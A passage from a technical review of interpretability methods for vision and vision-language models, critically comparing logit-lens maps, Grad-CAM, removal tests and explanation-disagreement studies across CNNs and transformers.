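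The settings that make a method's maps most plausible can also differ from those that make them most faithful. *LeGrad* (2024) builds maps from the gradients of attention in several layers of CLIP-type models. Using more layers improved the match with outlines for every model. In removal tests, more layers helped the two larger models, but the smaller ViT-B/16 did best with fewer. Choosing the number of layers by the match with outlines would therefore make ViT-B/16's maps less faithful by the removal measure.

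### Training the lens map to match the object

If a good match with outlines is the goal, one can train a network to produce it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, do this with an extra training objective called Logit Lens Loss. For a photograph with a box drawn around a cat, it is

loss = average of −log p(cat) over patches inside the box + average of −log(1 − p(cat)) over patches outside it

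where p(cat) is the probability that the logit lens gives "cat" at a patch in the last layer. Minimising the loss raises this probability inside the box and lowers it outside. The total training loss is the usual loss for predicting the next word plus half of this one.

They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters, with and without the extra loss. The table gives three results. The first is the overlap between the lens map and the object on RefCOCO, where a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt" identifies the object. The second is the share of phrases for which the model, when asked for the coordinates of the object's box, gave a box that overlapped sufficiently with the correct one. The third is accuracy on questions about whether an object is in the picture, after separate fine-tuning for that task.

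| Model | Result | Before fine-tuning | Usual loss | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Overlap of the lens map | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Correct stated boxes | 52.90 | 53.20 | 53.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Correct yes-or-no answers | 86.23 | 90.03 | 92.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Overlap of the lens map | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Correct stated boxes | 90.05 | 90.60 | 91.50 |
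| Qwen2.5-VL | Correct yes-or-no answers | 86.77 | 90.50 | 93.87 |

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the improved maps as more faithful, but the overlap can't establish that. They derive that the usual loss has zero gradient at the last-layer patch states, because these states no longer influence any word of the answer. Logit Lens Loss acts on exactly these states, so training could in principle make the maps match any outline, even that of the wrong object, without changing any word the model produces.

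The training did change the answers, since the layers that process the patches also process the text. The yes-or-no answers improved by 2 to 3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. When LLaVA had to state the coordinates of an object's centre in photographs from a different dataset, its median error fell from 12.95 to 9.21 pixels. These gains suggest that the model makes better use of location, but they don't show that it uses the patches the map marks. LLaVA's stated boxes improved by only 0.75 points, while the overlap of its maps rose by 6.6.

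The scores before fine-tuning give another reason to be cautious about judging maps by appearance. On RefCOCO, Qwen2.5-VL's lens maps overlapped with the objects better than LLaVA's did, 63.2 to 59.4. Yet Esmaeilkhani and Latecki remark that lens maps often work less well on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA, and their example pictures show scattered, confusing highlights.

### The same patches through another lens

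A lens map may also be poor because the logit lens can only return entries from the model's vocabulary and compares every layer with the same output weights. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replace those weights with stored examples. They run about 3 million image captions through the language model and store the words' states at several layers. They then describe a patch by finding the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's state. For a patch on a clock tower, the search might return "clocks" with the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

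In tests on 15 VLMs, GPT-5 was given the image region around a patch and the patch's five best matches, and judged whether any of the words fitted. Averaged over models and layers, it judged 68% of patches interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when patches were compared with the model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. Its verdicts agreed substantially with those of human annotators. The logit lens did far better in the late layers of some models, where it reached 60% to 80%. A tuned lens did not improve on it.

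Part of the gap arises because the logit lens tends to return the *next* word. On a picture of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" at the patch showing that word, while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", as in "couches" or "couch potato". A map for "couch" would therefore be bright at that patch with LatentLens and blank with the logit lens, although the patch's state is the same. A disagreement between a logit-lens map and a Grad-CAM heatmap may likewise disappear if the user switches to another lens.

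But these percentages don't measure how well a map would match an outline. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image, so a patch of lawn that returned "dog" could count as interpretable. The stored examples can also introduce errors. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues report that in three of the models, a few stored states were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each component of the vectors removed these false matches and raised the share of interpretable patches to roughly 50–80% in all layers.

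The LatentLens paper does not examine whether the words the method finds affect the model's answers, so its more readable maps may be more plausible without being more faithful.

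## What happens when the highlighted parts are removed

A heatmap that covers the dog implies that removing the dog will lower the "dog" score. Removal tests check this by removing the dog and measuring how the score changes.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes image patches one at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the class probability after each step. Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. With one map, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the average of all five values is 0.32. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average is 0.56. The lower average means that the first map ranks the important patches higher. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the patches in the same order, so a higher average is better. Vilas and colleagues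 used a similar removal test, which they also ran in reverse order.

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, ran both tests on three vision transformers. Two classified ImageNet photographs and one classified bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The comparison covered 17 methods, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and a random order as a control. SkipPLUS itself is a way of combining maps from several depths:

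map = Σₗ A(fₗ, xₗ), for l from the middle layer to the last

Here xₗ is the state that enters layer l, fₗ is the rest of the network from that layer on, and A is any attribution method. SkipPLUS combined with DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the layers, gave the best results on most measures. DecompX alone gave noisy maps when it started from the first layers, and starting later improved them considerably. This fits Rao and colleagues' finding that, in convolutional networks, the choice of layer explains much of the difference between methods.

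Grad-CAM did not rank first on any measure, but on the largest network it did better than GenAtt, a method that was designed for transformers and had led earlier comparisons. Grad-CAM's rank therefore depends on the network, as it does when saliency maps are compared with outlined objects.

The random order did surprisingly well at insertion, because vision transformers can often recognise an object from a scattered selection of patches. A high insertion score is therefore weak evidence for a map unless it is clearly higher than the random order's score. Random orders did poorly at deletion, because the model can still recognise the object after scattered patches are removed, which keeps the probability high. Mehri and colleagues also found that methods with good deletion scores tended to match object outlines well but do worse at insertion, so the two tests can rank maps differently.

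### What to put in the gap

The main objection to removal tests is that the score may fall because the network was not trained on images damaged in this way, such as one with a grey rectangle over the lawn. This can also distort comparisons between maps. Removing the parts highlighted by a smooth heatmap leaves one large hole, while a grainy map leaves hundreds of small ones, and the network may react differently to the two kinds of damage regardless of what evidence is lost.

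With a vision transformer, the experimenter can avoid grey rectangles by leaving the patches out of the sequence, as Mehri and colleagues did. The remaining patches keep their original position information. An incomplete sequence is still unusual for most networks, but it contains no artificial colours or edges. This method doesn't work for ordinary convolutional networks, on which people mostly use Grad-CAM, because they need a value at every position.

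Another option is to replace a token with the average of many tokens from other photographs. This removes what is specific to the image but keeps what image tokens have in common. But the average may not be a natural token. For example, the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have length 4, but their average, (2, 2), has length of about 2.8. The experiment therefore still needs a control that replaces tokens elsewhere in the image.

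Retraining is another solution, but it takes more computation. In ROAR (remove and retrain), the experimenter removes the highlighted parts from all training and test images and trains a new network on them. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, a loss of accuracy shows that the removed parts contained information the rest of the image didn't. But if the dog is removed, the new network may learn to use the lawn, even if the original network ignored it. The shape of the hole may also reveal the class, for example if the hole is shaped like a dog. Retraining therefore tests how informative the highlighted parts are for the task, not whether the original network relied on them.

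Removing only a small part of the image can also limit the damage. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, removed the top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels, because the unnatural input may dominate the result when more is removed. They tested maps for individual words in captions written by VLMs. For each word, they kept the preceding caption fixed and measured how much the word's log probability fell. A drop of 1 means the probability falls to about 37% of its original value.

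All three methods in this test start from lens readouts at the patch tokens. CAM is the simplest. TAM suppresses patterns that come from earlier words in the caption. ERCR, which the paper introduces, averages maps from three image sizes and then subtracts the pattern shared with earlier words. The table shows the drop after removing the top 10%.

| Model | CAM | TAM | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
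| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 | 0.758 | 1.043 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 | 0.968 | 1.260 |

In InternVL2.5-8B, the word kept 88% of its probability after the pixels ranked highest by the CAM map were removed, but only 29% after those ranked highest by the ERCR map were removed. The patches' states therefore contained information about what mattered to the output, but the simplest readout of those states mostly failed to show it. The published results don't include a test that removes pixels in random order, so it is unclear whether the CAM maps did better than chance on the InternVL models.

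That test did not include a gradient method. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) computed Grad-CAM maps in the image encoder of the VLM LLaVA-1.5, and these did worse at insertion than maps of the language model's attention. But this comparison used only eight examples, and the curves showed no consistent trend. A heatmap from the encoder also leaves out everything the language model does with the patches afterwards.

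### Removing an object's tokens from a VLM

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, removed patch tokens from LLaVA-1.5 just before the language model to test where information about an object is stored. The information could stay in the object's own patch tokens, or the image encoder could move it to register tokens, which are background tokens with unusually long vectors that seem to store information about the whole image.

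The photographs came from COCO, a dataset with outlined objects, and each contained one small object of the relevant kind. Neo and colleagues kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in it but failed once noise covered the object. This excludes cases where the model guesses a pillow because it sees a bed. It also means that the model's reliance on the object's pixels was a selection criterion rather than a finding.

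They replaced the selected tokens with an average over 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was there, or answer one of 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong. LLaVA-Phi is a related model with a different language model.

| Removed tokens | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | LLaVA-1.5, question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes or no | LLaVA-Phi, question |
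|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6 on average) | 33.33 | 15.38 | 33.33 | 47.46 | 28.48 | 41.51 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.79 | 51.28 | 86.67 | 82.89 | 86.48 | 96.23 |
| Highest integrated gradients (40) | 48.72 | 35.90 | 50.00 | 61.49 | 26.64 | 56.60 |
| Random (40) | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing the tokens on and around the object did much more damage than removing a larger number of tokens chosen by integrated gradients. When Neo and colleagues removed the register tokens, about three per image, fewer than 8% of answers became wrong in any test. The information is therefore mostly at or right next to the object's position, not in the register tokens. The random control shows that substituting average tokens does little harm in itself, but it is a lenient control because 40 random tokens scattered over a grid of 576 include, on average, fewer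 than one of the object's own. Replacing a solid block of background tokens would better match the damage done to the object.

The LLaVA-1.5 figures also seem to come from only about 40 of the dataset's 4,318 photographs. All the percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are whole multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. For example, 71.79% is 28 out of 39 and 48.72% is 19 out of 39, so the two selections differ by nine images. LLaVA-Phi shows the same pattern of results, and its yes-or-no percentages are fine-grained enough to imply several hundred images, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

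The experiment doesn't show that lens maps beat gradient maps. The object tokens came from human annotations, not from a lens. The gradient method was integrated gradients, which ranks tokens individually, while Grad-CAM's smoother maps would probably have selected a more compact region. The gradient method was also at a disadvantage in two of the three tasks, because Neo and colleagues computed its scores for the answer "Yes" to the yes-or-no question and reused that ranking for descriptions and open questions.

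### Removing part of an object

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) removed this handicap by computing integrated gradients separately for each task. The tasks were to list the objects in a photograph and to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. To select objects for the study, they used image-editing software to erase each object and fill in the background, and kept 2,248 objects that all the models recognised before the edit but not after it.

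The table gives the accuracy after replacing tokens with an average. In LLaVA, the selections in the last three rows each cover about 8% of all tokens. InternVL-3.5 processes a small version of the whole image and several enlarged sections. The object makes up 13% of the tokens in the small version and 10% in the sections, while the gradient and random selections cover 16%. The object's interior, which excludes its outermost tokens, makes up 3% to 5% of the tokens in both models.

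| Removed tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5 7B, box | InternVL-3.5 8B, naming | InternVL-3.5 8B, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10 | 35.34 | 83.30 | 72.64 |
| Object's interior | 55.29 | 31.73 | 81.85 | 72.35 |
| Whole object | 19.44 | 5.92 | 33.19 | 11.27 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 43.95 | 15.84 | 71.00 | 16.21 |
| Random | 56.58 | 35.09 | 83.02 | 70.46 |

Removing the annotated object again had a larger effect than removing the tokens selected by gradients, although the two were close for InternVL's boxes. The second row shows the problem of redundancy. Removing the middle of the object changed almost nothing, so a map that highlighted only the middle would fail a deletion test, even though those tokens may well have contributed to the answer. Integrated gradients did better with a similar number of tokens, since removing the top 4% lowered InternVL's box accuracy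 to 43.64%.

InternVL's two views of the image give an even clearer example. Removing the object from only the small version lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, and removing it from only the enlarged sections lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing it from both lowered accuracy by 50.1 points, far more than the two drops combined. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy rather than redundancy, but one would expect the same result if either view is usually enough to name the object.

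They also changed tokens without removing them. When they copied the object's tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted boxes grew to match. When they shuffled the tokens inside the object, LLaVA's box accuracy stayed at about 35%. They conclude that the model uses the tokens to mark the object's extent and that the arrangement of tokens within the object hardly matters. This holds for LLaVA, but the same shuffling reduced InternVL's box accuracy from 72.64% to 37.70%.

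### A count that came back

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5's patch tokens, using 170 photographs with larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, the object's name was the top word for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Choosing the best layer for each photograph favours the lens, but a map of the top words in LLaVA would still leave more than three quarters of the object blank on average. The removal experiments show that the object's tokens matter to the answer, so the blank patches are poor evidence that the model ignores them.

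The opposite also occurred in a picture of several apples, where some background patches decoded to a number that may have been the count. Replacing these patches' tokens did not change the model's description. This suggests that the model encoded the count but did not rely on it, as with the last-layer patches in Huang and Chang's vision transformer.

But the numbers still appeared in the lens readout after the replacement. Neo and colleagues had replaced the tokens at the language model's input, and its layers evidently wrote the numbers into the same positions again, using information from elsewhere. They suggest that the numbers may be a by-product of the language model's processing. That may be right, but the experiment never removed the count itself. Testing their suggestion would require removing the count by changing the state at the layer where the number appears, then asking the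 model how many apples there are.

### Wrong answers despite the right evidence

If a lens readout showed what a model relies on, the model should usually answer correctly when a patch decodes to the right answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined the cases where it doesn't. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe called VELens to check whether its patch tokens contained evidence for the right answer.

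VELens starts from a logit-lens ranking of the vocabulary at each patch of the annotated object. For a red traffic light, the score of a patch is

s = colour words ranked below "red" / all colour words other than "red"

Averaging s over the object's patches gives one number per layer. A simple classifier, trained on labelled objects, uses these numbers to decide whether "red" is present. A second classifier checks whether the model has located the traffic light, and VELens reports evidence only if both classifiers give a positive result. The patch tokens come before the question, so they can't receive information from it. Any evidence for "red" must therefore come from the image or from what the model associates with the image.

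VELens found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − n / n′

Here n is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and n′ is the same share after adding noise to the object. For LLaVA, n is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that n′ was about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. An upper bound comes from blurring everything except the object, but the blur changed the detection rate so little that this bound is not very informative.

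The lower bound is valid only if the probe finds evidence no more often when the evidence really is missing than it does after the noise. This may not be true, because a photograph without clear evidence of red can still contain red reflections or a red car nearby, and these could mislead the probe more easily than noise does. The conclusion for LLaVA would hold despite a fair amount of such error, because the guaranteed share would drop below one half only if the probe wrongly found evidence in more than 69% of the errors that had none. For Qwen, the limit is 40%.

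A more basic problem is that the probe may report evidence for a colour that the patches don't favour. With 11 colours, a patch that ranks "green" first and "red" second gives "red" a score of about 0.9, so VELens could report evidence for "red", depending on the threshold the classifier learned. If the model then answers "green", its answer reflects its internal state, and "encoded but unused" would be the wrong description. It would help to know how often the probe also finds evidence for the model's wrong answer.

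The most accurate version of the second classifier uses the attention from the object's name in the question to the object's patches. That attention is already part of how the model uses the image, so the classifier could count a failure to attend to the traffic light as missing evidence. This would make the estimates too low, whereas the problem with the colour ranking would make them too high.

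Veikherman and colleagues then tested whether the models could make better use of the evidence. At every layer, they multiplied the attention weights from the text to the object's patches by about 7.4 before rescaling all the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong.

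The difference in correction rates supports the probe, since its output predicted which errors were more likely to be corrected. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the evidence was sufficient in most of them. The correction rates also lack a baseline. In a question with five shapes to choose from, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option would give the right answer a quarter of the time. Increasing attention to a different region of the same size would show how many corrections depend on attention to the object.

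Even if the true share is well below 84%, the result is a reason for caution about lens maps. A map could label the traffic light "red" in a photograph for which the model answers "green". Unlike a dataset with a planted shortcut, such a photograph gives no sign of what the model used instead.

### Where the model uses what the lens shows

Changing the decoded concept at one position, while leaving the rest of the state alone, is a more precise test than deleting a patch. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, did this in the 34-layer language model Gemma-3-4B-it. Their prompts asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, so the model had to get from "Dallas" to Texas and then to "Austin".

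The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" at two positions: at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. To replace Texas with California, Zahedi and colleagues changed the state h at one position as follows:

h′ = h − (h · o) o + s |h · o| n

Here o and n are the Jacobian-lens directions of the old and new words, each with length 1, and s is the strength of the change. The formula removes the old word's component and adds s times as much of the new one.

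With s = 4 at the city's position, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and the success rate was 98% for cities and capitals around the world. At the last position, the same change succeeded in at most 8% and 22% of pairs, respectively. In the Dallas example, changing the last position made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the readout there affected the output, but the model did not use it to work out the capital. Random changes never worked. A lens map alone would have shown "Texas" at both positions without revealing this difference.

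A readable word may therefore have no role in producing the answer, and a model can also rely on information that the lens doesn't show. In tasks that asked for antonyms or French translations, copying the whole state of a different word into the prompt changed the answer to match in 80% to 88% of cases, so the model relied on these states. But the Jacobian lens mostly returned formatting symbols for them in the early and middle layers, and swapping the words' lens directions almost never changed the answer to match.

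These results compare when a concept becomes readable with when it affects the answer, though only for one model, on prompts it answered correctly. Replacing the hidden state at the city's position with one from another prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25, because later positions already held the information. At the city's position, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state's name among its top five words from layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. In the Dallas example, "Texas" did not become the Jacobian lens's top word there until layer 28, so a map of only top words would have shown it after that position had stopped affecting the answer.

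Image patches in LLaVA-1.5 seem to behave similarly. Neo and colleagues found that the object's name was most often the logit lens's top word around layer 26 of 33. But when Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a run with the object into a run without it, the heads that restored the answer were mostly in layers 11 to 16. Blocking attention to the object in the late layers had little effect. Neo and colleagues, who blocked only the route to the last text position, saw the largest loss in layers 15 to 24. By either measure, the lens map looks best after the model has already extracted most of the information it uses from the patches.

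The logit lens can also lag at the position of the answer. Joshua Batson, who worked with Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) on a tool that describes internal states in sentences, measured this in Qwen 2.5 7B with problems such as 7 × 24 = 168. He replaced the states at the equals sign and the digits of the result with states from problems with a different result. Replacing them at layer 20 rarely made the model output the other result. The probability of that result rose between layers 22 and 24, then levelled off, whether he used the state from a single problem or an average over many. The logit lens had barely begun to show the answer by layer 24.

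The remaining layers still had to turn the state into a form that the output matrix could decode, and Batson suggests that a different decoding might have revealed the answer earlier. Anyone using the logit lens to find where the model reached its answer would have picked too late a layer.

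## Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer on the same image

Suppose a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 both label a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog". Grad-CAM on the ResNet highlights the dog's head, while the logit lens on the transformer ranks "dog" first at the patches covering the dog's body and much of the lawn. The maps conflict, but they come from different methods and different networks, so either difference could explain the conflict.

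A brief search found no study that measures how well Grad-CAM and logit-lens maps agree. The closest studies use a method other than the logit lens on the transformer. *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (2024) compares Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional baseline with attention maps from a model that includes a vision transformer, and finds the attention maps more visually appealing in four examples. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM and two related methods to a ResNet-50, and a form of relevance propagation to a vision transformer, then compared the maps with recordings of where people looked. Both studies used different methods on the two networks, so neither can separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

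### Separating the tools from the networks

Applying both tools to both networks gives four maps of the same photograph. The table shows how well pairs of these maps would agree under three idealised explanations of the conflict.

| Maps compared | The networks use different evidence | The tools differ in both networks | The tools differ only in the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the convolutional network, lens on the transformer | Low | Low | Low |
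| Both tools on the convolutional network | High | Low | High |
| Both tools on the transformer | High | Low | Low |
| Grad-CAM on both networks | Low | High | High |
| Lens on both networks | Low | High | Low |

The usual comparison gives the same result under all three explanations, so it can't distinguish them. The other four pairs can.

At the layer that a ResNet averages, Grad-CAM is algebraically a logit-lens map with the negative values removed. The usual comparison, Grad-CAM on a ResNet against the logit lens on a transformer, therefore compares lens maps from two networks. The maps may still conflict because a position's readout is a contribution to the logit only in the ResNet.

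### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

The first missing map requires deciding how to apply Grad-CAM to a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* counts well over 100 plausible versions for a single ViT-B/16. Choosing among 12 layers, six places within each layer and two ways of weighting the channels already gives 144 combinations. For a photograph of a terrier, some versions marked the dog, some marked its surroundings and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer.

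Few papers explain which version of Grad-CAM they used. Of the 175 papers in the audit, 101 cited only Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their version or cited work that had applied the method to transformers.

The weighting can determine whether Grad-CAM agrees with the lens. One version averages the gradient over the patch tokens, much as the original method averages it over positions. Another takes the gradient at the class token and applies it to every patch:

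G(i) = ReLU( Σₖ F(i, k) ∂y/∂F(class, k) )

Here F(i, k) is component k of patch token i, F(class, k) is the same component of the class token, and y is the class logit. After the final normalisation, y is the class token times the output weights, plus a bias. The gradient of y with respect to the class token is therefore the output weights, and the sum is exactly the lens readout at patch i. In this version, the two tools agree on every photograph, except for the negative values.

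That agreement is not evidence of what the network relies on, because patch tokens at this depth can no longer affect the answer. Averaging the gradient over those tokens would give a blank map, so a researcher could report perfect agreement or none for the same network, layer and photograph by changing one setting.

For the four-map comparison, the closest equivalent of the original Grad-CAM method takes the normalised tokens that enter the last attention layer and averages their gradient over the patches. Normalised tokens at the start of a layer are also commonly used.

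### The lens in a convolutional network

The second missing map uses a technique older than the name "logit lens". Each residual block in a ResNet adds its output to its input, much as transformer layers do. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) placed the final classifier directly after earlier blocks and measured its accuracy on small photographs.

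Their main network had 54 blocks in three stages, with 16, 32 and 64 channels. The classifier needs 64 channels, so they could apply it only in the last stage. They also built a ResNet with 100 channels throughout, which let them apply the classifier after every block. In all their networks, accuracy rose very gradually from block to block.

They explain this with a Taylor expansion. If block j adds Fⱼ to the state h(j), the loss after the last block, N, is approximately

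loss(h(N)) ≈ loss(h(i)) + Σⱼ Fⱼ · ∂loss/∂h(j)

where the sum runs over the blocks from i onward. Training lowers the loss, so it favours blocks whose output points against the gradient. In the trained networks, the blocks' outputs did so on average, most clearly in the later blocks. These blocks also changed the state only a little, and removing one of them barely affected accuracy. The later blocks therefore mostly refine an answer that the classifier can already read, which is the condition under which a lens works well. The first blocks of some networks changed the state by up to twice its own length, so a lens is less trustworthy there.

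Jastrzębski and colleagues measured accuracy and did not make maps, but their classifier could produce them with one change. It normalises the channels, applies a ReLU, averages over the 8-by-8 grid and multiplies by the class weights, so leaving out the averaging gives a CAM after each block. In ResNet-50, this works after only the three blocks of the last stage, whereas in ViT-B/16 it works after all 12 layers.

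Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, took similar readings in ViT-B/16 by applying the classifier to the class token after each layer. Fine-tuning on blurred photographs raised accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Among photographs where the correct class ranked first at some layer, it first did so at an earlier layer, on average, after fine-tuning. These layer-by-layer readings can be compared with the ResNet's accuracy by depth, but not with a heatmap.

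### Do the two kinds of network use different evidence?

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that networks combine image patches in different ways. A compositional network bases its decision on many patches jointly, so removing a few lowers its confidence but may not change its answer. A disjunctive network can reach its answer from any of several smaller sets of patches. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, made networks much less compositional than layer normalisation, which is common in transformers. Training a transformer to imitate a convolutional network made it more disjunctive. So some of the difference between the two families comes from components and training methods that designers could swap.

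*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) summarises a controlled 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues, in which convolutional networks and vision transformers with the same training matched activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training objective and images affected the match more than the architecture did. Networks that match brain activity equally well could still rely on different parts of a photograph, but the result is a good reason to match their training before attributing a difference between their maps to architecture.

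Maps can also differ widely between convolutional networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used six pretrained convolutional networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They trained ten versions of each and made Grad-CAM maps for all of them. Maps from versions of the same network had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, but maps from different networks agreed much less, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Maps made by masking parts of the picture had correlations near zero between most networks. When similarly accurate models produce different explanations, this is called the Rashomon effect.

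A low correlation between a ResNet and a transformer can show that transformers are special only if it is lower than the correlation between the ResNet and another convolutional network of similar accuracy.

Comparisons with human judgement don't settle the matter either. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer applied Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient method that scores whole regions, to two convolutional networks and two transformers. They measured how much the resulting maps overlapped with the regions that people had marked as important in 100 ImageNet photographs.

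| Network | Kind | Overlap with Grad-CAM | Overlap with XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks match people better than transformers do with XRAI, and that transformers do better with Grad-CAM. Their figures support only the XRAI conclusion. With Grad-CAM, Swin scored highest and CaiT, the other transformer, scored lowest, and the transformers' average was slightly below that of the convolutional networks. Swin came last with XRAI, so one tool is not enough to rank networks. The two transformers may differ with Grad-CAM because Swin averages its patch tokens, as a ResNet averages its feature maps, whereas CaiT has a class token.

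Stefani and colleagues found that training can change how well a network's maps match human gaze, even with the same architecture and method. On chest X-rays, they fine-tuned one vision transformer fully and another with most of its weights frozen. The mostly frozen one matched a radiologist's gaze better (similarity of 0.65 versus 0.48) but was less accurate (73.8% versus 81.3%). They also point out that two networks' maps can both match human gaze poorly and still agree with each other, so comparing each with human gaze can't replace comparing them directly.

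### The disagreement problem

Explanations often conflict even for a single network. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

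Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four calculate the share of top k features that two explanations have in common. One of these ignores rank and sign, and the other three require the shared features to match in rank, sign, or both. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, using rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both put in the same order.

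Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, not including Grad-CAM, on tables, news texts and photographs. For a text classifier, usually fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in two explanations. For a ResNet-18, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide whole regions of a photograph, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on how finely a method divides the image. That is plausible, but the two comparisons also involve different methods. Rao and colleagues' finding that blurring brings fine and coarse maps closer together is better evidence for this explanation.

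In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether a defendant would be classed as high-risk. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they noticed a disagreement, their reasons for choosing one explanation fell into three main groups:

- The method had a better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition (32%).
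- LIME and SHAP were the right methods for data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the network. With photographs, choosing by intuition favours plausible maps over faithful ones.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. Krishna and colleagues' figure of 86% for practitioners without a principled approach therefore represents only 12 people.

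In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make explanation methods agree. Their training objective rewards both accuracy and correlation between the scores from two methods, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these methods ordered the same way rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use, it rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, agreement also rose, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

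Training a network for consensus between explanations may be useful to someone who can choose which network to deploy. But it produces a different network, so it doesn't show which explanation of the original was right. Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that the training makes the network closer to linear. In a linear network, the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing. They also acknowledge that more consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable.

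### A protocol for one photograph

ResNet-50 produces a 7-by-7 map of a 224-pixel photograph, and ViT-B/16 produces a 14-by-14 map. Each ResNet cell covers the same area as four patches, so averaging the transformer's values in two-by-two blocks gives a second 7-by-7 map. Stretching the ResNet map would turn 49 values into 196 without adding information. The averaging should come before any ReLU. A block with the values 3, −1, −1 and −1 averages 0, but it would average 0.75 if the ReLU came first.

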